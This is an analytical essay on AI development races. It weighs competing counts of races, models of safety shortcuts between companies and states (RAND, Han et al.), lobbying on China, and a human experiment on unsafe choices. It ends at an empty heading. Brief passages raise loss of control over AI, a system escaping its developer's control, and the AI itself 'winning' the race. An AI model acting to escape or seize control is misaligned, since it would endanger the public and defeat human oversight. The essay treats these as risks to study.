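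Kahl and Mitre's list of five AI races should be counted as four, because the race to the bottom is an effect of racing in the other contests. They use the term to mean that competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety, which makes misuse, accidental military escalation and loss of control over AI more likely. Nobody gains anything by finishing this race first, and Kahl and Mitre describe it as one to avoid.

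The other four differ in who is ahead. According to Chivvis and Kahl, about 75 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI is in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 percent is China's. But China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States. In the Stanford lecture, Kahl said that other people had counted six, eight or ten races and that the exact number did not really matter. That is right for his purpose, which is to show that a country can lead in one respect and trail in another.

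Kahl's second list relies on the carry-over test, but two of its items are hard to separate. Companies use chips and data centers to build the best models, so a contest over them is largely a contest over an input to the frontier race. The spread of a country's technology abroad also depends on chips. Kahl told the Stanford audience that a lack of good chips was the one thing holding China back from building data centers around the world. Under the inputs test, the contests over frontier models, over chips and data centers, and over the spread of technology abroad count as one.

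Efficiency, which is on the Brookings list, is also hard to count as a separate race. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power. But a company that gets more out of each chip is still trying to build a better model, so it is still competing in the frontier race. Adoption and physical integration offer different rewards, such as developers who build on Chinese models and sales of robots and self-driving cars. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise treats diffusion, the spread of AI into use, as a second race in Africa, and says the US is missing it while racing China to the frontier.

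Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's but putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. If that is China's plan, the two countries have different goals, and both could succeed. Cohen is less sure that the goals differ that much, because Chinese models improve as they spread, Beijing is also pursuing AGI, and American models are also entering business, schools and health care.

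Späth divides the field by competitor instead of by activity. The United States and China are in a contest where falling behind makes it harder to catch up. Other states cannot build everything that frontier AI requires, but most do not need to, because freely available models match the best closed ones within three to six months. These states compete over the terms on which they depend on foreign chips, data centers and models. Their contest still depends on the American and Chinese one, because the free models catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Späth warns that if the leading labs found a reliable way to prevent this, states that had built their plans on free models would be stranded.

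### The case that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson deny that there is even one AI race, mainly because they think the prize for coming first is small and brief. The space race ended clearly when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no such event in AI. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. A commercial lead would be short because customers switch easily between models and the leading labs change places in the rankings every month.

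Their other argument is that knowledge leaks between companies. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also copy each other directly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose. When the leader speeds up, its followers may therefore do the same.

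Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. AI developers also depend on factories for their chips, but rivals can copy much of their other work.

These arguments make the prize smaller but don't reduce it to zero. Even without a finish line, a competition can offer repeated prizes if each new model earns its maker a few months of extra sales. A short lead can also be valuable for security. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave a few dozen companies time to strengthen their defenses. Kahl argued that a lead of even six or eight months was worth having for this purpose, and asked the audience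 to imagine China with the same lead. Arbel and Tokson themselves consider an American lead worth having, but they object to treating it as more important than everything else.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, raises a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). Grace argues that acting as if there is a race doesn't mean the incentives are those of a race, because companies may be hurrying to build AI when hurrying is bad for them. Grace compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace suggested that the winner of the race might be the AI itself.

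Whether this objection succeeds depends on what rivals would do. In the earlier example, Larkfield preferred building AGI (−20) to leaving it to a competitor (−80), but only because somebody was going to build it anyway. If the competitor would stop when Larkfield stopped, both would get 0, and Larkfield would lose 20 by going ahead. Grace writes in *Time* that whether hurrying is worthwhile depends partly on how others respond, how much safety a slower pace adds, and how bad it is to come second. Grace worries that companies skip this question and use the race to justify both endangering other people and giving up on coordinating with rivals.

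A lab that expects a large reward for finishing first has the same reason to skip tests whether or not that expectation is correct. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

### The case for a decisive lead

Arbel and Tokson concede that a lead might last in one case, where an AI system that can do AI research improves itself, then uses the improved version to improve itself further (recursive self-improvement). They doubt this would give the leader a durable advantage, because returns on research usually diminish and chips, factories and electricity would limit the pace. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

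How much a lead is worth during that process depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same rate. If their systems double in capability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. In both cases, the rival closes the gap only when the leader slows down. Diminishing returns would eventually slow the leader, but it might have a very large advantage for months before then.

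Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks such an advantage would decide everything else. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. Kahl, who otherwise counts several races, told the Stanford audience that if self-improvement depends on a great deal of computing power, it could bring a profound first-mover advantage past some threshold. Developers already take the possibility seriously. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on its progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

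A leader would still have to turn better AI into lasting power. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while rivals catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics would stop mattering. Supporters of a decisive lead need to answer both questions, and Arbel and Tokson's list of conquest, destruction and threats shows how drastic the answer might be. If self-improvement is fast and the leader is willing to use its power in this way, most of the contests in this section are parts of one race, but if self-improvement is slow, there are many contests with smaller prizes.

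### The test that matters for safety

All of these counts concern strategic advantage, meaning who is ahead, in what, and for how long. Several sources raise safety concerns, but none divides the races by whether pressure in one would make competitors less careful in another.

Two contests can affect each other's safety even if they share no prize or rival. When a rival's chatbot put pressure on Larkfield, the company took testers off its defense system, because its own chatbot needed the same testers. For safety, the most important question is therefore whether two contests share scarce inputs.

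This test is useful only within a single organization. Two companies may buy chips from the same manufacturer without either testing less as a result. Even within one company, new demand for testers takes them from other work only if managers cannot hire more in time.

Carry-over can also raise the cost of delay. Suppose a month of extra tests on Larkfield's chatbot would save the company $12 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers, but cost $10 million in sales. Larkfield would run the tests. Now suppose the missing income and user data would also lower its chance of winning the $600 million frontier prize by one percentage point. The delay would then cost $16 million, more than the tests would save, so a company that cares only about profit would release the chatbot without them.

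By these standards, chatbots and AGI are one race at any company that works on both with the same chips and staff. A Ukrainian drone maker is in a separate race from the frontier labs. A lab that supplies targeting software to the Pentagon, however, may not be able to keep that work separate from the rest. Drug design and advertising are separate races unless one company does both with the same staff and chips. The number of races that matter for safety therefore varies by company. Even companies that share no staff or chips may be connected if one builds its products on the other's model.

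## Races between companies and races between states

OpenAI and Google compete over AI, and so do the United States and China. A company and a government may both want the same model finished before its rivals, but they gain different things from it and answer to different people. So one may have reason to run a safety test that the other would skip.

### A company and a government as racers

A company races mainly for money, and usually earns something even if it comes second. A government may also fear for its security. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that a government's fear of coming second depends on the technology as well as the rival. A state that comes second with a new fighter jet is only slightly worse off, even against a bitter enemy, so it has little reason to skip tests. If a government believes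 that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, the prize is enormous and the government has a weaker incentive to be safe than a company does.

However, a government bears more of the damage from a disaster than a company does. A company can lose no more than it owns. If Larkfield is worth $100 billion and its model does $500 billion of damage, Larkfield goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining $400 billion. A government whose own citizens suffer the damage has reason to count all of it, which should make its safety incentive stronger. It has less reason to count damage abroad. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government and used, endangering people around the world.

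Companies are easier to punish than governments, because customers can leave, injured people can sue and regulators can impose fines. A secret weapons program has no customers to lose, and voters can punish only what they find out about. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, by Emery-Xu and colleagues' count, Soviet voters could not remove the government. Weak punishment reduces a government's incentive to be safe, most of all in autocracies and secret programs.

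Governments also know less about their rivals' progress than companies do. A frontier lab can buy access to a competitor's model on the day it is released and test it. Soviet biologists, by contrast, worked in closed cities that most maps left out. A government that has to guess at a rival's progress may overestimate it and rush unnecessarily. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Secrecy also makes it hard for two governments to slow down together, because neither can verify that the other is doing so.

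Companies can only promise each other restraint, but a government can bind every company within its borders, so a careful company can ask for a law that slows its competitors as much as itself. No authority can bind two governments in this way, so a treaty lasts only as long as both prefer to keep it. This makes a race between American companies easier to stop than one between the United States and China, provided that the US government wants to stop it. But the US government is also competing with China, and it may see a rule that makes American labs safer as a disadvantage.

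### What models of state races assume and find

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, reduce a government's choice to one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the normal path while the other accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. Accelerating against a rival that holds back pays if

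(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the prize. Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 12, so if c is 5, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. Both end up with 65, although both would have had 70 if they had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If c is 20, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 70 instead of 62. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back, because it loses c in either case. Greater danger therefore makes an agreement stable but does not create one. Each government still needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

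*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, lets the United States and China sabotage each other, an option missing from the company models. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated rounds can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once the players take into account the accumulating dangers of misuse and loss of control.

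A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, which makes any agreement harder to verify. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how much speed actually improves a state's chances. They add luck to Armstrong's model, in which the higher score (capability minus safety) always wins. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

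1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the outcome is a coin toss. If m is very large, the smallest lead is certain to win.

If two equally capable states have an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe success is worth only 0.1 to each of them, and each has an expected payoff of 0.55 when both take full precautions. If one state cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its score rises by 0.1. With m at 1, this raises its chance of winning only from 50 to 52.5 percent and lowers its expected payoff to 0.52. With m at 30, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 95 percent and its expected payoff to 0.86. A government convinced that a few months will decide everything has this incentive to cut safety, whether or not it is right.

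Decisiveness, m, also determines whether openness helps. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.44, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6. At that value, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Openness mainly shows weak states that they are too far behind to win by taking risks when races are less decisive, but in more decisive races it mainly shows close rivals that any shortcut could affect who wins. Openness can therefore make a race safer even if the two sides have no agreement to monitor.

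Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a false belief can make a government hurry, but missile counts don't show whether it skipped precautions.

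Two extensions of the model are directly relevant to AI. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. In the first extension, the loser's tests are dangerous too, and both states take fewer precautions because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This fits frontier AI, since a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never takes the lead. The second extension assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to be less careful.

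In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state gains technical knowledge over time and can wait, deploy a weaker but safer AI, or deploy the most powerful AI it can build. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

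More enmity never makes this race safer, but narrowing the gap between the rivals sometimes does. A lagging state that hates losing and is close enough to win by taking risks deploys its technology before it is safe. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose unsafe development, but they were individuals playing a game, with no country to protect.

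Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one example, one state is ahead of the other and enmity is 0.3. Both states can hold off on deploying the most powerful version if it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster at each attempt, but both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17 percent. An improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements make the race safer, because both states are already deploying everything they have.

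### How the China argument joins the two races

All these models treat a country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that governments guide what their companies do. In the United States, companies also influence the government, often by warning about China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2017. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same warning against SB 1047, a California bill that would have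 required safety tests on powerful models. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and gave it as a reason for looser copyright rules.

American officials cite competition with China as a reason to speed companies up. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said R1 showed that Biden had hampered American companies with the order without asking whether China would hamper its own. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

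Companies draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposes export controls and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter controls. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported two research organizations that helped shape Biden's China policy.

Warnings about a race with China can weaken companies' safety incentives. Suppose a bill would fine Larkfield heavily for releasing an untested model, and Larkfield helps defeat it by warning about China. Larkfield still gains as much from beating its rivals, but testing saves it less money than it would have under the bill, because there are no such fines to avoid. This weakens the safety incentive for Larkfield and every other lab the bill would have covered, including those that never lobbied.

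When companies cite competition with China to lobby for weaker AI rules, any weakening is spillover from the race between states only if fear of China changed the lawmakers' decision. The lobbying doesn't show that it did, because companies would gain from weaker rules even if China had no AI industry. The argument also doesn't always succeed, since California passed a law on frontier developers.

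The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China could be correct even if it serves the interests of those who make it. Chhabra (2025), a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told senators that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilizing vast resources to overtake the United States. Anthropic argues that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that democracies should not squander their lead in computing power. If AGI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that loses to an authoritarian rival may never recover. Slowing down also might not prevent a disaster, because the rival could cause it instead.

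Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts much of this case. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed the industry "absolutely correct". But he was still looking for a way to both restrain the technology and stay ahead. By this reasoning, the United States can slow down only to the extent that it keeps its lead over China.

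A lead over China can allow more safety work, as a long lead does in Armstrong's model, so export controls that keep China behind could give American labs time for tests. But an American lab also has American rivals close behind. Suppose Larkfield is eight months ahead of any Chinese lab and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it stops for two months to run tests, the competitor overtakes it, even though China is still six months behind. Only a rule that binds both American labs would let them use the national lead for safety. Companies that cite China to defeat such a rule are giving up the main safety benefit of being ahead of China.

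How much a rule sets a country back also depends on how long it delays a model. One month of tests would use up only part of the six to nine months' lead that Kahl cited, but delaying every new model by a month could eventually use up all of it. Slowing American development might also slow China's, because Chinese developers copy American models. The essay *America First* describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could control the pace of AI development without China's agreement.

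*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that dropping safety measures makes a country more secure. Supporters of that assumption can cite a long tradition in international relations that says a much stronger state deters attack. But unlike a missile, which mostly threatens the enemy, a model that its developer can't control also threatens the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race it provokes, and that a race could start a war if one side feared the other was about to pull ahead. They also note the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that spying probably gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two sooner.

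A wider lead is not always safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model, chip controls would reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to gamble on catching up, but could increase it if they left China desperate and still able to win.

### Whether Chinese developers run the same race

The case for hurrying rests on the assumption that China would use an American pause to reach AGI first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Transformer, the government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to it, and Beijing has not pooled the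 country's computing power in one project.

Chinese companies' commitment to building AGI is harder to judge. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it, but their companies' funding suggests a smaller effort. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that other Chinese developers compete mainly on cost and adoption. A company that wants factories to use its models has less reason to take risks to reach AGI first.

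Chips hold these companies back more than money does, according to DeepSeek's chief executive, as quoted by a speaker at a Johns Hopkins debate and reported by IT Brief New Zealand. Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is the key factor and that many weaker chips can replace better ones up to a point.

Chinese labs have fewer chips than American labs, so a safety test takes up a larger share of their computing power and leaves less for training. But the shortage also keeps them behind the frontier, where they can see which American models turn out to be dangerous before they build something similar. A lab can use that time to prepare safeguards, or it can skip them to catch up.

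The open release of models, common among Chinese developers, changes who bears the harm. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block customers and fix faults. Once it releases the model for download, users can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies. The developer gains users and influence while much of the harm from misuse falls on strangers, so it has less incentive to keep the model safe after release. It should therefore test more thoroughly beforehand, but it will do so only if someone makes it pay for the harm or it cares about the victims. Open release does let outside researchers examine the model, so rivals and governments have to guess less about it.

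American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. If either country committed to restraint, the other would lose less by holding back. Neither the talks nor Beijing's plans show how thoroughly a Chinese lab tests a model before publishing it.

American talk of a race may also affect the safety debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that any safety test was canceled as a result. If Chinese officials rejected a safeguard for this reason, pressure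 from Washington would have weakened safety at companies that American law does not reach.

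## Short races and long races

Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, is in several races that end at different times. It wants to release its next chatbot before a competitor does, a race that lasts weeks or months. It hopes to be the first to build a system that can do AI research without human help or outperform human experts, which may take years, though nobody knows how many. It also wants hospitals, factories and offices to use its models. New technologies usually take decades to spread through an economy, because companies have to replace machines, retrain staff and reorganize their work.

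### The safety work each race leaves time for

In the weeks before a release, Larkfield can run the tests it already has, pay outsiders to try to make the chatbot misbehave, fix the worst faults and offer the product to a few customers first. It has no time to invent a new kind of test or retrain the model from scratch. If Larkfield releases a model every three months, an extra week of tests takes about 8 percent of the interval. A six-week delay, the minimum that Anthropic announced for training its next model in November 2026, would take almost half.

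A race that lasts years leaves time to protect models against theft, train outside auditors, pass laws and research how to make models do what their developers intend. But nobody knows when the race will end. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance each year that some company finishes. A safety project that takes one year then has a 75 percent chance of being ready in time, a three-year project 42 percent and a six-year project 18 percent. Even a lab that cares deeply about safety may therefore prefer small improvements to a slow project that would solve the problem properly. Competition can also shorten the time available, as it does in Gan's model.

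As AI spreads through an economy, there is time to learn from accidents. Hospitals can report the mistakes of a diagnostic program, courts can decide who pays for them, insurers can charge careless users more, and regulators can write separate rules for each use. This works only if the early accidents are small enough to recover from, as when a hospital can simply stop using a faulty program. A developer may be unable to shut down a system that has escaped its control.

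### A model with rounds and a final prize

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts built their model in *To regulate or not* around the length of a race. Two developers compete to dominate a field of AI. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish. In every round the two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a final prize B, which they split if they tie.

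Safety costs c in each round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at speed s instead of 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. Its probability of losing everything it has gained to a disaster is p if it takes shortcuts in every round, and p/2 if it takes them in half the rounds. In each round there is also a chance f that an unsafe developer is exposed and earns nothing from the market in that round.

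If both developers are safe throughout, each earns an average per round of

B/(2W) + b/2 − c.

If both are unsafe, each earns

(1 − p) × (s × B/(2W) + (1 − f²) × b/2).

If only one of them is unsafe, it wins the whole prize and earns

(1 − p) × (s × B/W + (1 − f) × s × b/(s + 1)),

while its safe rival earns

f × b + (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) − c.

A race counts as short if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit b, and long if B/W is much smaller.

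Suppose B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and f is one half. The short race in the table has 100 rounds and a 60 percent risk of disaster. The long one has a million rounds and a 20 percent risk.

| Average payoff per round | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Both unsafe | 30.6 | 1.206 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 60.5 | 0.972 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 1.8 | 1.800 |

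In the short race the prize is worth 100 per round, so losing it reduces a developer's payoff far more than being safe does. A developer earns more by taking shortcuts whether its rival is safe (60.5 versus 51) or unsafe (30.6 versus 1.8). Both developers therefore take shortcuts and earn 30.6 each, although a rule that made both of them safe would give them 51 each.

Exposing shortcuts would not be enough on its own to change an unsafe developer's choice. Even if every shortcut were exposed, the developer would lose all its market income but could still win the prize, and it would earn 60 against a safe rival. A regulator would have to threaten the prize itself or limit the developer's speed.

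In the long race, the prize adds only a hundredth of a point per round, so the developers are mainly competing for customers. A developer caught taking shortcuts loses its share of the market to its rival. Each developer therefore earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does, so both are safe and earn 1.005. If both took shortcuts they would earn 1.206, because each would save the cost of safety and the risk is too small to cancel that saving. Han and his coauthors conclude that in such a race a regulator should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring developers less closely.

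### When a rule helps

The risk of disaster matters as much as the length of the race. In short races, the model gives two thresholds.

Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p. Shortcuts therefore raise their average payoff if s × (1 − p) is more than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent.

The second threshold depends on imitation, since developers in the model tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe behavior spreads if it earns more than unsafe behavior against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In a short race, this happens if the risk p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Above that level, an unsafe developer is so likely to destroy its own gains that it has reason enough to be careful without a rule, so a safety rule is useful only if the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. With five developers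 instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because at least one of them is more likely to take shortcuts and win.

Three of the four researchers gave a simpler version in an article for The Conversation, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*. They wrote that there are "hundreds" of AI races. They called the short ones sprints and the long ones marathons, and advised regulators to start with the races due to end soonest. They also said that competitors who always ignored safety always won the simulated sprints. In the full model, this holds only when the risk is not too high.

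How long a race lasts is also a poor guide to whether it is a sprint. Suppose that Larkfield and a rival share $1 billion in sales each quarter, and that AGI would bring the winner a prize of $1 trillion. If a round is one quarter, the prize per round falls to the level of sales only after 1,000 rounds, or 250 years, so a race to AGI that took 20 years would still be a sprint in the model. With a prize of $20 billion, it would fall to that level after five years. A race to release a minor update may have such a small prize that it is a marathon in the model even if it ends next month. To tell sprints from marathons, regulators would need to estimate the prize as well as the end date.

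### How far to trust the advice to take risks

The advice to encourage risk-taking depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and bystanders. In the long race above, shortcuts gain each developer about 0.2 per round. If they caused the public more harm than that per developer each round, encouraging them would make society worse off.

The model also counts payoffs per round instead of per race, which rewards unsafe developers for finishing early. Over the whole long race, two safe developers would earn about 1,005,000 each and two unsafe ones about 804,000. In the short race with a 20 percent risk, which is low enough that the model favors shortcuts, the totals are 5,100 and 4,080. Counting per round makes sense for companies that start another race as soon as one ends, as with product releases, but much less for a race to AGI, which will presumably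 happen once.

Two other assumptions make the model's races harsher than some real ones. The first is that the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of AI races assume this, but that labs can also share safety tests or agree to spread extraordinary profits more widely. The second is that every developer competes with every other on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Shortcuts became less common in both short and long races, and regulators could influence the whole field through a small number of well-connected companies.

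The model treats each race separately, which is its most important feature for the question of how many AI races there are. *To regulate or not* acknowledges that AGI will probably require solutions to several smaller problems, which developers may solve in separate races of different lengths, but leaves this to future work. The model therefore cannot show how a sprint to the next release affects safety in the longer race it is part of.

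### An experiment with people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of the short race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of the race was nine rounds.

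Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but then risked a setback that would take away everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their smaller earnings and faced no setback.

Two participants who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, participants therefore had a lot to gain if both chose Safe.

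Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a person's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

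The figure was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the others behaved, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. So the lower risk is only one possible reason for the difference.

The main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict, so some are more likely to be due to chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. Someone who chose Unsafe 45 percent of the time after a rival chose Safe would choose it about 65 percent of the time after a rival chose Unsafe.

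The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one.

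The payoffs alone do not make players copy each other. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended most on the level of risk. Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

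### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

Participants who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings, and only if they won or tied. They could therefore avoid the risk by losing, which would not protect them in a shared catastrophe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and then copy the rival, staying half a step behind for the rest of the race. The player loses but can expect 16.6 points with no risk. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, matching the rival from the start would bring only 6.8 points.

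If a single disaster with the same 90 percent probability took both players' earnings, staying behind would be worth only about 1.7 points, and matching the rival would again be worth 6.8. Self-interested players would then have more reason to race. People might also be more careful if their choices could hurt others, but the experiment did not test this. A willingness to gamble with a few pounds is also weak evidence of what somebody would do if lives were at stake.

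Han and his coauthors examined shared disasters in their model, where a safe developer can lose some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a disaster. Their results for short races hardly changed, but this is not very reassuring, because a safe developer that loses a short race has almost no earnings to lose. In the example above it earns 1.8 per round, compared with 51 when both developers are safe. It would lose much more in a catastrophe that also destroyed things outside the race. In long races, where a safe developer has more earnings to lose, sharing the risk made shortcuts more common, because being careful no longer protected those earnings.

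The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's shortcuts than that they would ignore a danger to everyone.

### Whether habits carry over

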